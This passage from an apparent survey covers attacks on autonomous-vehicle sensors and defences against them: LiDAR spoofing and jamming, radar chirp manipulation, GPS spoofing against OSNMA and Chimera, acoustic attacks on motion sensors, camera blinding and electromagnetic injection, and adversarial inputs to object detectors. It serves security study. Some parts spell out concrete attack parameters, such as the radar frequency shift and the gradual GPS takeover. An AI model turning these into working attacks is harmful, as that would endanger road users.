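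High-frequency removal, introduced by Sato and colleagues, does not require the attacker to predict the LiDAR's pulses. The attacker fires pulses faster than the LiDAR does, so that at least one lands in every receive window. If this pulse is stronger than the true echo, the LiDAR reports it instead, at a distance that depends on when it arrived. The points of a real car scatter along the lines of sight, and some vanish because they fall outside the measurable range. This is jamming rather than spoofing, because the attacker does not control where the false points appear. An older form of the attack, which used a continuous beam, erased only a metal plate of about 40 by 40 centimetres for less than four seconds. With the rapid pulses, Apollo's detector missed five real cars in 100 consecutive scans, over more than ten seconds.

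The table shows the number of points that each attack added or erased, with the share of the attacked points in brackets.

| LiDAR | Obstacle for the attacker | False points added | Erased by physical removal | Erased by high-frequency removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 (98.5%) | 6,621 (96.9%) | 5,358 (78.1%) |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 (82.9%) | 9,711 (82.9%) | 8,778 (72.2%) |
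| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 (79.9%) | Not possible | about 19,200 (79.9%) |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 (19.4%) | Not possible | 4,108 (24.8%) |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Random timing | 321 (0.1%) | Not possible | about 206,000 (91.3%) |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing, unusual wavelength | 28 (43.8%) | Not possible | 28 (43.8%) |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 (2.1%) | Not possible | 113 (2.1%) |

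Some of these differences have little to do with the security features. The OS1-32 did well because it filters out light at the wavelength of the team's laser, and the team could not obtain a strong enough laser at the sensor's own wavelength. This protects the sensor only while such lasers remain hard to obtain. The L515 also uses an unusual wavelength but has no such filter, so the same laser worked. Its range is only 9 metres, so most of the points displaced by the attack would have fallen out of range. This probably explains why the attack erased hundreds of thousands of points but added only 321.

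The sensors in these measurements stood still, at most 10 metres from the laser, and the researchers could adjust the aim until the attack worked. Sato and colleagues expect their beam to work from hundreds of metres away, but they did not measure that and left attacks on moving vehicles to later work. They also couldn't buy the LiDARs that Waymo builds for its own robotaxis. A count of points does not show whether a car would brake or crash.

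### How much random timing helps

According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), the researchers who attacked the VLP-16 in 2017 suggested random pulse directions and waveforms, a narrower receiving angle, and several sensors with overlapping views as defences. Manufacturers randomised pulse timing for a different reason, to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another.

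The randomness of the intervals between laser shots differs widely from one LiDAR to another. Sato and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 5 nanoseconds for the Helios, while the intervals of the OS1-32 were spread evenly between 1.4 and 1.8 microseconds. An attacker who always assumes the average interval would misplace points by typically 0.75 metres on the Helios and by up to 30 metres on the OS1-32 (d = ct/2), so a false car would be much less distorted on the Helios.

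The paper gives distances about twice as large, 1.5 metres and 58 metres, apparently because it omits the division by two. Its simulations used the larger values, so they probably overstate the protection, at least for the Helios. In these simulations, injected cars fooled five detectors 80% to 100% of the time without random timing, and 16% to 34% of the time on average with it. However, detectors trained on some other datasets remained easy to fool.

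It is not obvious how random timing would help against high-frequency removal, because a pulse lands in every window no matter when the window opens. Sato and colleagues still rate its effectiveness against removal as high. The rating is based on the Helios, where simulated removal succeeded 35% less often than on the VLP-16. But they attribute the lower share of erased points on the Helios mainly to its 70-degree vertical view, which their laser did not fully cover. In the middle of that view, the attack worked about as well as on other models.

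Their driving simulation gave consistent results. A car running Apollo approached a stopped car at 40 km/h, ten times for each setting. Without an attack, it always stopped in time. When high-frequency removal began 18 metres or more before the stopped car, the Apollo car crashed in every run with either the VLP-16 or the Helios. When the attack began at 10 metres, it never crashed with either sensor, presumably because it was already braking.

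Relays also remain possible, since the attacker responds to a pulse the sensor has already sent. They are a minor threat to most scanning LiDARs, because the false points appear in the attacker's direction and behind the attacker. They matter more for a flash LiDAR, which lights up a broad area with each shot. On one such sensor, the Leddar Pixell, a relay moved an entire row of points from the real objects' positions to far in the distance.

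Random timing is still worth using. It rules out both the physical removal attack and the false car that appears nearer than the attacker. It does not reduce range, adds little delay and poses no risk to eyes.

### Marking the pulses

Pulse fingerprinting lets the receiver reject light that lacks the right fingerprint. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement, and Sato and colleagues concluded from the recorded light that the interval between them is probably the fingerprint, although the manufacturer has not documented it. Their blind fire injected only 113 points, when two attack pulses happened to have the right spacing.

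In the driving simulation, the car with the XT32 never crashed, even when the attack began at 20 metres. High-frequency removal still hid the stopped car from the detector in up to 32% of single-scan tests, but evidently not for long enough stretches to mislead the tracker. Fingerprinting helped less against injection. Some detectors report a car from a few dozen points, so about 100 false points in the right places are often enough to produce a false detection. An attacker who knows the most likely interval could try to place them.

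A longer code would be harder for an attacker to match by chance, but eye safety limits how much light a LiDAR may emit in a given time. If each measurement uses N pulses, each pulse can have only 1/N of the power. The light returning from an ordinary surface falls with the square of the distance, so the range shrinks by a factor of about √N. A sensor that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. Sato and colleagues suggest looking for codes that need few pulses, or using wavelengths that the eye tolerates better.

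A group at Keio University in Japan, where several members of that team work, has followed the first suggestion. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a LiDAR chip that puts a second secret into the same two pulses. For each shot k, it randomly chooses both the interval Δtₖ between the pulses and the ratio rₖ of their strengths. It accepts a pair of incoming pulses with measured interval Δt̂ and ratio r̂ only if

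|Δt̂ − Δtₖ| ≤ τ and |r̂ − rₖ| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the tolerances (τ is no longer the attacker's delay). The interval alone is a weak check, because a rapid train of attack pulses contains many pairs and some will have nearly the right spacing. The paper gives the example of a pair 290 nanoseconds apart that passes for one of 300, and cites a 2025 trial in which an adapted attack defeated timing-only fingerprints at driving speed.

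The ratio is a useful second secret because it survives the journey. A dark, distant pedestrian may return a tiny fraction α of the light, but both pulses take the same path within a few hundred nanoseconds, so the fraction cancels:

αA₁ / αA₂ = A₁ / A₂

This holds as long as the receiver responds in proportion to the light. If strong attack light saturates the receiver, the ratio is lost. An attacker has to match both the interval and the ratio. If a random pair has a 10% chance of matching each one, and the two are independent, it has a 1% chance of matching both.

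The group tested the idea with a pedestrian target 40 metres from the prototype, under a high-frequency removal attack. Every measurement failed without the check, and the pedestrian disappeared. With the check, 73% of the points remained and the pedestrian was visible.

Nonaka and colleagues ran this strength check on recorded data, not on the chip. They scanned the scene twice under attack, with the LiDAR's laser set to a different strength each time. They have not yet shown the chip generating and checking random pairs within a single shot. The tests were indoors and covered only one attack, which did not imitate varying strengths. The researchers acknowledge that a relay attack would need a different defence, because it returns the LiDAR's own pulses with their interval and ratio unchanged.

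### Finding the true echo again

A fingerprint has to be in place before the attack. Another approach uses the waveform that most LiDARs already record, which is the intensity of the incoming light over the whole receive window. These sensors normally keep only the time of the highest peak. During high-frequency removal, that peak usually comes from the attacker, but the true echo often remains in the waveform as a smaller peak.

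The digitised signal still contains the true distance, which is lost only when the sensor picks a peak. Later processing can therefore recover it, a possibility PyCRA had ruled out. The point clouds from the two roads may be indistinguishable, but the waveforms used to produce them can be told apart.

Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, trained a neural network to find the smaller peak. Many modern LiDARs measure several directions at once, and the network relies partly on this. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so its pulses appear in every receiver at the same moments. The true echoes arrive at different times because the objects are at different distances. The network labels each moment of each waveform as background, echo or attack. The software then deletes the attack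 and takes the highest remaining peak.

The simplest way to use this clue is to average the simultaneous waveforms and subtract the average from each. On simulated attacks, this put at most 46% of the points back within half a metre of their true positions. The network restored 83% to 90% when the LiDAR measured at least four directions at once, compared with about 3% without a defence. It still restored 68% to 73% when the LiDAR measured only one direction at a time, so it must also use other clues, such as the unusually even strength of the attack pulses.

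The group trained the network only on simulated waveforms, then tested it on a real LiDAR that a manufacturer had helped them modify to output its waveforms. Under attack, detectors found almost nothing. After reconstruction, the best detector recovered 92% of the vehicles that the attack had erased in stationary scenes and 73% of those erased while driving at up to 30 km/h. These are shares of vehicles, so they can't be compared directly with the 73% of points that survived in the test of the Keio chip.

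The method processed about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for a car. Its weakness is that it does not always generalise well between datasets. A network trained on simulated attacks in one dataset restored 90% of the points there but only 59% in another, although training on the second and testing on the first gave better results. Yoshida and colleagues tested one kind of attack in the real world. An attacker who knew about the defence could vary the strength of the pulses, but would find it harder to send different light to receivers a few millimetres apart.

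The method also addresses only jamming. When an attacker creates a complete false car, the false peaks form a plausible shape, and the group did not test whether the method could still detect them from their waveforms.

### Coherent LiDAR and radar

A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR emits a steady beam instead of pulses. The beam's frequency rises over time, and the sensor mixes the returning light with a copy of the outgoing light. Only light that stays in step with this copy produces a clear signal, so ordinary laser pulses from outside have little effect. Nonaka and colleagues say that FMCW LiDAR has some inherent robustness, but that its cost has kept it out of most cars. Sato and colleagues had none among their nine sensors. In principle, a relay could still produce a clear signal by returning the LiDAR's own light, which would be in step with the copy.

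Car radar works in the same way with radio waves. Each sweep in frequency is called a chirp. If the frequency rises at a rate k, an echo that returns after t = 2d/c differs from the outgoing wave by f = kt, so the distance is

d = cf/(2k)

With k at 30 megahertz per microsecond, a plausible value for a car radar, an object at 30 metres produces a difference of 6 megahertz. To measure speed, the radar compares successive chirps. A car approaching at 10 metres per second comes half a millimetre closer in the 50 microseconds between two chirps. This shortens the round trip by 1 millimetre, about a quarter of the wavelength at 77 gigahertz, which the radar detects as a change in the echo's phase.

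The equation shows why radar lacks the protection that timing gives a LiDAR. An attacker 30 metres away can receive the chirp, raise its frequency by 3.6 megahertz and send it back. This reduces the difference between the transmitted and received frequencies from 6 to 2.4 megahertz, so the radar reports an object at 12 metres. The attacker does not have to predict anything, because a chirp lasts for tens of microseconds and a reply that begins a fraction of a microsecond late still overlaps with nearly all of it. A further shift of about 5 kilohertz makes the object appear to approach at 10 metres per second and changes its apparent distance by less than 3 centimetres.

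Changing k at random from one chirp to the next can protect the radar, because the attacker's fixed shift of 3.6 megahertz then corresponds to a distance that varies with k. The false object appears at 3 metres when k is 20 megahertz per microsecond, at 12 metres when it is 30 and at 16.5 metres when it is 40. A real object at 12 metres appears at 12 metres for every value of k.

Delaying the chirp by τ instead of shifting its frequency adds cτ/2 to the measured distance for any k. With random chirps, as with random LiDAR timing, an attacker can therefore make a false object appear behind the attacking device but not in front of it. An attacker who measures k within the first microsecond of each chirp could still adapt the frequency shift for the rest of it.

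All of these radar figures are calculations for an ideal sensor. Measurements are needed to determine how fast a real attacker can follow the changes and how much precision the radar loses when successive chirps no longer match.

### False points made inside the sensor

Random timing, fingerprints and waveform analysis all examine the incoming signal. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) falsified a LiDAR's output without altering that signal. The malicious code they installed in an Ouster OS1-128 edits the points after the sensor has processed the light and before it sends them to the vehicle. They wrote this firmware for research, with technical help from the manufacturer in a closed test environment, and it does not exploit a known flaw in the sensors on sale.

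The code does nothing until a short coded light signal activates it, and it needs no further light after that. This removes the main practical difficulties of laser spoofing, which are aiming precisely, timing the signal exactly and keeping the beam on a moving sensor. The signal worked from about 90 metres away outdoors, by reflection off walls and ceilings indoors, and on a car passing at about 55 km/h. Hallyburton and Pajic report that it eventually worked in every setting they tried, but they give no success rate per attempt. Sunlight occasionally activated the code.

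Because the code writes the LiDAR points directly, it can avoid the flaws of points forged with a laser. In one scene, the density of points on a false person was within 5% of that on real people nearby. Three attacks were each demonstrated once on an autonomous military-style vehicle with its normal software and working cameras. The code shut down the LiDAR and triggered an emergency stop, placed false people in the way until the vehicle abandoned its route, and deleted the points from a traffic barrel, which the vehicle then hit.

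The attacker needs access to the sensor's software before the attack, for example through a supplier or an update. A digital signature on the firmware does not protect against malicious code that was already there when the manufacturer signed it. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend that the vehicle regularly verify which code its sensors are running, a check that is not yet standard.

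## Laboratory measurements on satellite receivers, motion sensors and cameras

A LiDAR can mark its own pulses and reject echoes that lack the mark. Satellite receivers, motion sensors and ordinary cameras send out no pulses, so they cannot use this defence. A satellite receiver can instead check a signature from the satellite. Gyroscopes and cameras have no sender to sign what they measure, so their protection depends on how the false signal gets into the hardware.

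### Position from arrival times

A satellite receiver has to work out four numbers: the three coordinates of its position p and the error b of its own inexpensive clock. For each satellite i, whose position sᵢ is in the satellite's message, it multiplies the apparent travel time of the signal by the speed of light c. The result is

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − p| + c·b

Four satellites give four equations, enough to solve for all four numbers. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a 1-microsecond error in one arrival time changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 metres.

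If every signal is late by the same amount, the calculated position does not change, because the receiver treats the delay as an error in its clock. In the simplest relay, the attacker picks up all the signals with one antenna and rebroadcasts them. This delays them equally, so the victim calculates the position of the attacker's antenna. To choose a different position p′, the attacker has to time each satellite's signal separately so that ρ′ᵢ = |sᵢ − p′| + c·b′. A receiver that picks up more than four satellites usually checks whether all the distances are consistent with one position, but this check would not detect the attack, because the false distances all match p′.

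Chen's *Survey of Detection Techniques for GPS Spoofing in Connected Vehicles* attributes the vulnerability of GPS to its weak and unencrypted signals. The codes of the civil signals are public so that anyone can build a receiver, but this also lets anyone generate the signals. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the Earth, and signal strength falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 1 kilometre from the receiver therefore needs only one 400-millionth of a satellite's power for its signal to arrive equally strong.

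The genuine satellite signal is weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise. The receiver finds it by sliding a copy of the satellite's code along the incoming data until the copy lines up with the code in the signal. The match peaks when the two are exactly aligned and disappears when they are off by more than about a microsecond. After finding this peak, the receiver tracks it as the satellite and the vehicle move.

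In a gradual takeover, the attacker first aligns a counterfeit signal with the genuine one, which changes almost nothing, then makes the counterfeit slightly stronger and slowly shifts its timing. The receiver follows the stronger signal, and its calculated position drifts without a jump. At 1 metre per second, the position is 60 metres off after a minute. To align the signals, the attacker must know the victim's position to well within 300 metres, which is difficult with a moving car. A cruder method is to jam the receiver until it loses the satellites. It may then lock on to the counterfeit when it searches again.

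Both versions leave traces that receivers can monitor. Jamming interrupts the signal, and the position or the clock often jumps afterwards. In a gradual takeover, the total power rises, and the two peaks distort each other while they overlap. However, signals that bounce off buildings also produce second peaks, so a strict threshold would cause false alarms in cities.

### Signed messages from Galileo

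Galileo, the European system, protects its messages with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Satellites send data so slowly that a full digital signature on every message would take up too much of the signal. OSNMA uses short tags instead and publishes the key for each tag afterwards.

Galileo's operators first create a long chain of keys. They choose the last key at random and calculate each earlier one with a one-way function H:

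Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ)

Anyone can calculate H, but reversing it is impractical. The satellites use the keys in the opposite order, starting with the earliest. A receiver that has key Kᵢ can therefore confirm that the key belongs to the chain but cannot work out Kᵢ₊₁. The operators sign the first key with an ordinary digital signature, which the receiver checks with a public key.

Every 30 seconds, a satellite sends tags that it has calculated from its navigation data using a key that is still secret. The receiver stores the data and the tags. In the next 30 seconds, the satellite publishes the key. The receiver applies H to the key repeatedly until it reaches one it already trusts, then recalculates the tags and compares them with the stored ones. A tag has 40 bits, so a random guess has about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of being right.

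Once a key is public, an attacker can calculate valid tags for any data. The receiver must therefore reject data that arrive after the satellites publish the matching key, which requires an independent clock accurate to within about 30 seconds.

The European Union declared OSNMA operational in July 2025, but it protects only receivers whose manufacturers have built in the check. Like other signatures, it covers the message but not its time of arrival, so an attacker can still relay the signal with a delay. The clock check does not prevent this, because it tolerates a difference of 30 seconds, while a delay of one microsecond shifts a distance by 300 metres. An attacker can also create a counterfeit signal with different timing, because each symbol of the message lasts 4 milliseconds, which is long enough to read it from the genuine signal and copy it.

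### Marks in the GPS code

Chimera, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed for a newer civil GPS signal, makes this kind of copying much harder. The satellite signs the message and replaces a small share of the elements in the fast code that receivers use to measure arrival times. The replacements depend on a key that the satellite has not yet published. The receiver records the raw signal, waits for the key and checks whether the right elements were in the right places.

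Each element lasts about a microsecond and arrives far below the noise, so an attacker with a small antenna cannot read the elements one by one and copy them. Large directional antennas could make them readable. An attacker can also still rebroadcast the whole signal, including the marks, after a delay.

The check also takes time. A receiver that gets Chimera's key from the satellite waits about three minutes, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 3.6 kilometres. Receivers with a second data link could get the key within seconds. OSNMA takes 30 seconds, in which the same car travels 600 metres. In August 2025, the United States launched an experimental satellite, NTS-3, to test Chimera and other techniques. Regular GPS satellites did not broadcast Chimera at that time.

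### Where the signals come from

Genuine signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while a single attacker usually sends all the counterfeits from one place. A receiver with two antennas can detect this difference even if the messages and their timing are perfect. A wave that arrives at an angle θ to the line between the antennas reaches one of them slightly earlier, which shifts its phase by

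Δφ = 360° · (D/λ) · cos θ

where D is the distance between the antennas and λ is the wavelength, about 19 centimetres for the main civil GPS signal. With the antennas half a wavelength apart, satellites at angles of 30, 60, 90 and 120 degrees produce phase differences of 156, 90, 0 and −90 degrees. If one transmitter at 75 degrees imitates all four, each of them shows a difference of 47 degrees.

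This check also works against relays, because a rebroadcast signal comes from a single antenna too. It needs space for a second antenna, which is easier to find on a car than on a small drone. Reflections add errors, and an attacker with several transmitters in different directions could imitate the expected pattern, but each transmitter would have to stay in the right direction as the vehicle turns.

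Chen sorts the published detection methods into signal processing, machine learning, anomaly detection, cryptography and sensor fusion. Methods that combined several techniques or sensors were generally more robust. Machine learning achieved high accuracy but needed a lot of training data. The reported scores can't be used to rank the methods more precisely, because researchers used different datasets and simulators, and Chen found no standard benchmark. A detector with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. If it checks the signal once a second and misclassifies 1% of genuine signals, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour.

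### Signals that a sensor was not built to measure

A counterfeit satellite signal is the kind of signal a receiver is designed to accept, but motion sensors and cameras also respond to signals they were not designed to measure. Xiao and colleagues divide these responses into two types. An out-of-range response occurs when the signal is of the intended kind but too strong or too fast, such as a laser that overwhelms a camera. A cross-field response occurs when the sensor reacts to a different form of energy, such as sound that moves a part inside a gyroscope. Manufacturers mainly test how accurately a sensor measures its intended signal, and datasheets do not document these vulnerabilities.

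The accelerometers in cars, drones and phones contain a tiny mass on springs. Acceleration displaces the mass by a distance x, from which the circuits calculate

a = −kx/m

where k is the stiffness of the springs and m is the mass. A gyroscope keeps a similar mass vibrating along one axis. When the chip rotates, the Coriolis force deflects the mass sideways in proportion to the rate of turn. Both sensors measure how far a mass has moved, whatever moved it.

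Sound can move it too. The effect is normally negligible, but at the mass's natural frequency each push adds to the one before, as on a swing. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, described the result as a simple sum:

ŝ(t) = s(t) + A · cos(2πft + φ)

Here s is the true acceleration, ŝ is the measured one, and A, f and φ are the strength, frequency and phase of the vibration that the sound causes. To test the formula, the researchers shook an accelerometer 70 times a second while playing a tone at the sensor's natural frequency. The output was the sum of the two vibrations.

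### How a fast vibration becomes a slow one

The false vibration has thousands of cycles a second, far more than any real movement of a vehicle, so it should be easy to recognise. But a sensor that takes too few samples turns it into a slow one, an effect called aliasing. If fₛ is the number of samples per second, the apparent frequency is

fₐ = |f − n·fₛ|

where n is f/fₛ rounded to the nearest whole number. A vibration of 20,010 hertz sampled 200 times a second gives n = 100 and fₐ = 20,010 − 20,000 = 10 hertz. The vibration completes 100.05 cycles between two samples, and the samples reveal only the last 0.05. After 20 samples, or a tenth of a second, these fractions add up to one apparent cycle. Software cannot filter this out without also removing genuine movements at 10 hertz.

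At exactly 20,000 hertz, every sample would fall at the same point in the vibration's cycle, and the sensor would output a constant false value. In a gyroscope, this would be a false rotation rate, which would cause a growing heading error.

Aliasing also makes precise control difficult. If the sensor's clock runs 0.01% fast, it takes 200.02 samples a second, and n·fₛ becomes 20,002 hertz. The constant value then becomes a 2-hertz oscillation that largely cancels out over time. An attacker who wants a steady error has to keep correcting the tone.

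A second route goes through the amplifier, which cuts off signals that are too strong. If it cuts the peaks and troughs unequally, a vibration that averaged zero now has a positive or negative average. The next filter removes the fast vibration but passes the average, because the sensor should be able to report constant acceleration.

Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They found 75% vulnerable to "output biasing", which exploits weak filtering and aliasing, and 65% to "output control", which exploits the amplifier. They used a cheap speaker to add 3,000 false steps an hour to a fitness tracker. They also steered a toy car through a smartphone app by playing a music file on the phone that disturbed its accelerometer. A pedometer and a toy have much less protection than a flight controller, so these results are better evidence of control over a sensor's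 output than of control over a vehicle.

### A drone that always fell and one that did not

Two years earlier, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, tested 15 types of gyroscope with a speaker 10 centimetres away. Seven types resonated, and their output fluctuated up to 31 times as much as it did without the sound. Twelve chips of one model all reacted within a band of frequencies about 5% wide, so an attacker can learn most of what they need by testing another copy of the same sensor. The other eight types are not necessarily safe, because the datasheets of five of them list a natural frequency that the test did not detect.

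They then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and mounted a small speaker on them, 10 centimetres above the sensor. The first drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its software calculates part of each motor command as

P = u − G·g

where u is the pilot's command, g is the gyroscope's reading and G is a fixed factor. Another part depends on how quickly g changes. When the readings fluctuated wildly, both parts outweighed the pilot's command, and the motors jumped between their minimum and maximum speeds. The software did not check whether the readings were plausible. In a simulation, 37% of the recorded disturbance was enough to produce the largest possible swings.

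The second drone kept flying normally. Its gyroscope resonated only around the vertical axis, and the drone had a magnetometer, which measures the same rotation from the Earth's magnetic field. Son and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to the magnetometer, but they did not test this by repeating the flight without it.

They calculated that a very loud commercial sound source could bring down the first drone from 37.58 metres away. The figure accounts only for sound weakening as it spreads and assumes that the attacker can keep the beam on a moving drone. According to Xiao and colleagues, the longest range at which anyone had demonstrated a sound attack on this type of sensor was 7.7 metres.

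Their survey also describes flight controllers as immune to most false vibrations faster than about 5 hertz, because a drone's body is too slow to follow them. This seems to contradict the 20 crashes. The difference is probably the strength of the vibration. The speaker was so close that it drove the motor commands to their limits, which a weaker vibration would not do.

Steering a drone is harder than making it fall. In 2019, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen listed as an open question whether sound could precisely control all three axes of a motion sensor at once, or keep control for longer periods. Tu, Rampazzi and Hei (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks*, point out that many earlier attackers adjusted their signals by reading the victim's sensor data, which a real attacker usually can't see. Their system instead observes the victim's movements from outside and continuously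 corrects the signal. They used it to manipulate a self-balancing scooter without access to its electronics. Having to observe the target throughout the attack would be a serious restriction with a drone in flight.

### Protecting motion sensors

Foam or a solid housing around the sensor weakens the sound before it reaches the mass. Trippel and colleagues consider this impractical for many devices because it adds size. A louder source can also make up for the loss.

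A filter before the sampling stage prevents aliasing if it blocks the natural frequency well enough. Trippel and colleagues argue that better amplifiers and filters would remove the vulnerability. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen are more doubtful, citing work that suggests filters and an additional reference mass do not stop these attacks. No analogue filter blocks a frequency completely, so how much a filter helps depends on how strong a vibration the attacker can produce.

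Existing sensors can also change when they take samples. In out-of-phase sampling, the sensor averages two readings taken half a vibration cycle apart. The false parts of the readings, A·cos θ and −A·cos θ, cancel. At 20,000 hertz, half a cycle lasts 25 microseconds, and the vehicle's true motion barely changes in that time.

Random sampling catches the vibration at a different point each time. For a vibration of amplitude A, the error remaining after averaging N readings is typically A/√(2N), or a tenth of A for 50 readings. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, note that these methods do not help against a constant false signal. If the amplifier has already produced a false average, every sample contains it, regardless of timing. They also report that other researchers have used a low-cost circuit to bypass PyCRA, which detects attacks on signal-emitting sensors by pausing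 the signal.

Duplicate sensors with different natural frequencies also help, but adding them to a drone requires changing the circuit board and the flight software. Xiao and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, a single accelerometer containing several masses with different natural frequencies.

### Light and sound against cameras

A camera pixel collects charge in proportion to the light it receives until it is full. More light produces the same maximum value, so a strong laser can hide whatever is behind the glare. According to Xiao and colleagues, researchers have blinded optical sensors from more than 10 metres away, in some cases with cheap hand-held equipment. The attacker doesn't need to know the sensor's model, because all of these sensors saturate. Keeping the beam on a small lens from far away is harder and often requires a fixed mount.

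Silicon image sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Cameras usually have a filter against it, but a bright enough source can still leave a spot in the image. Most cameras expose the rows of an image one after another, so an attacker can use a flashing light to brighten some rows and not others, leaving stripes. A camera that exposes its rows in random order would scatter these stripes.

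Software cannot recover the true brightness of a saturated pixel, whereas the LiDAR waveforms under high-frequency removal often still contained the genuine echo as a smaller peak. A large saturated area of an image is easy to notice, though, and a vehicle needs a safe response to it anyway because low sun can have the same effect.

Sound can blur a camera's images by disturbing its image stabiliser, which uses a gyroscope to measure shaking and moves the lens or image sensor to compensate. If sound makes the gyroscope register a false movement, the stabiliser blurs an otherwise sharp image. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, or 32 pixels per degree, a false rotation of 10 degrees per second during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second smears each point over about 6 pixels. This would matter little for a nearby lorry but could hide a pedestrian only 15 pixels wide. The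 attacker controls the blur only indirectly, through the same unstable aliasing as in other motion sensors.

### Radio waves in the camera cable

Electromagnetic injection corrupts image data as they travel from the sensor to the processor. The connecting cable acts as an antenna, and the voltages it picks up change pixel values or destroy whole rows. When rows are missing, the processor assigns the wrong colours to those that follow, which produces coloured strips across the image. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the performance of vision software sometimes fell by more than 50%. The attacker needs no line of sight because radio waves pass through many materials.

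However, the range is short. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the antenna was 5 to 20 centimetres from the sensor, and at 20 centimetres the strips were no longer visible. They say doubling the distance takes about four times the power. By that rule, an attack from 10 metres would need about 40,000 times the power of one from 5 centimetres, unless a directional antenna concentrated the signal. Local limits on radio emissions prevented the team from testing longer distances.

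Their defence uses pixels that manufacturers permanently cover to measure a sensor's background noise. No light reaches these black pixels, so their values should barely change, whatever the scene. An injected signal disturbs them along with the rest of the row. If the normal noise is ν and the attack adds δ, the method raises an alarm when

ν + δ > T

for a threshold T just above the normal noise. The team also applied a threshold to several statistics of the black pixels' values. The best of these was the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread, and it did about as well as the test on individual values. Other researchers have protected simpler sensors with a dummy circuit that picks up interference but not the genuine signal. A camera already contains such a dummy.

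The table gives the results, with standard deviations, for the four image sensors tested. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of missed attacks equals the share of false alarms.

| Image sensor | Columns of black pixels | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 16 | 4.2% |
| IMX708 | 4 | 0.9% |
| IMX378 | 4 | 1.2% |

The check took about 0.14 milliseconds per image on a small single-board computer, compared with 100 to 200 milliseconds for a neural network that made almost no errors. Temperatures between 14 and 50 degrees Celsius hardly affected the black pixels' normal values.

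Most manufacturers do not give users access to the real black pixels, so the team covered ordinary ones with opaque material. This is a reasonable substitute, since the two differ only in the cover. Choosing each threshold to balance the errors in the collected data is a greater weakness, because it tends to make the results look better than they would on new data. The team used a plain sine wave for all the attacks and did not test an adaptive attack designed to spare the black pixels.

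Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have a 0.027³⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷, chance of escaping detection for one second at 30 images a second. This assumes that errors in successive images are independent, which is unlikely. In the test on individual values, the OV5647's error rate stayed at about 2.5% when the team doubled the black columns from 16 to 32. The remaining misses are therefore probably attacks that hardly disturb the black pixels, and such an attack, if missed in one image, will probably be missed in the next. These attacks may also damage the image less, but the team did not measure how much an undetected attack can mislead an object detector.

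False alarms are a more immediate problem. With a false alarm rate of 2.7%, a camera that takes 30 images a second would produce about 49 false alarms a minute. Requiring several suspicious images in a row would remove most of them if they occur at random, but would add a delay of a fraction of a second.

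## Dataset tests of object detectors and their defences

False sensor data may make a vehicle's software report a car that is not there, depending on the object detector. Researchers usually test detectors on recorded images and scans. Purely digital attacks are the simplest case because the attacker can set every input value directly.

### How an attacker computes a small change

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. An attacker who has a copy of it can work backwards through the chain to find how much the network's error would grow if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these sensitivities, one for each pixel, is the gradient in the formula from *TOG*.

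A linear model shows why invisible changes can have a large effect. Suppose it computes a score s = Σ wᵢxᵢ from the 3,072 colour values of a small image, and every weight wᵢ is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight, the score rises by

ε · Σ |wᵢ|

With ε at 0.031, or 8 brightness levels out of 255, the score rises by 0.95. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.017. A real network is not linear, so the attack takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

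The attacker can also look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. For point clouds, Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, give a version that moves each point i by a small vector δᵢ in three dimensions and minimises

L = L_adv + λ · L_per

L_adv is low when the detector makes the error the attacker wants, L_per grows with the size of the movements, and λ sets the balance between the two.

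Defences against bounded changes to images have improved but remain incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 186 adversarially trained networks, all tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 98 networks were tested against attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. The best network classified 75.28% of the attacked images correctly, and the average was 53.44%. Without an attack, the best network classified 93.6% correctly, so the attack turned about 18 in every 100 images from right to wrong. The best ordinary network scores 99.5% on unaltered images, so the protection also lowers accuracy by about 6 points.

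The networks in this comparison date from 2018 to 2024. Their scores are upper limits, since an attack designed for a specific network might find more errors than a standard set of attacks does. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, the average score was 46.69%, even though the attack could change each value by only half as much.

### Sixty points against Baidu Apollo

In 2019, Cao and colleagues combined this digital method with a real laser. Their equipment could inject about 100 false points into a 16-line LiDAR, 60 of them reliably. Because they worked indoors, they added the false points by computer to scans that Baidu had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's detector on the result.

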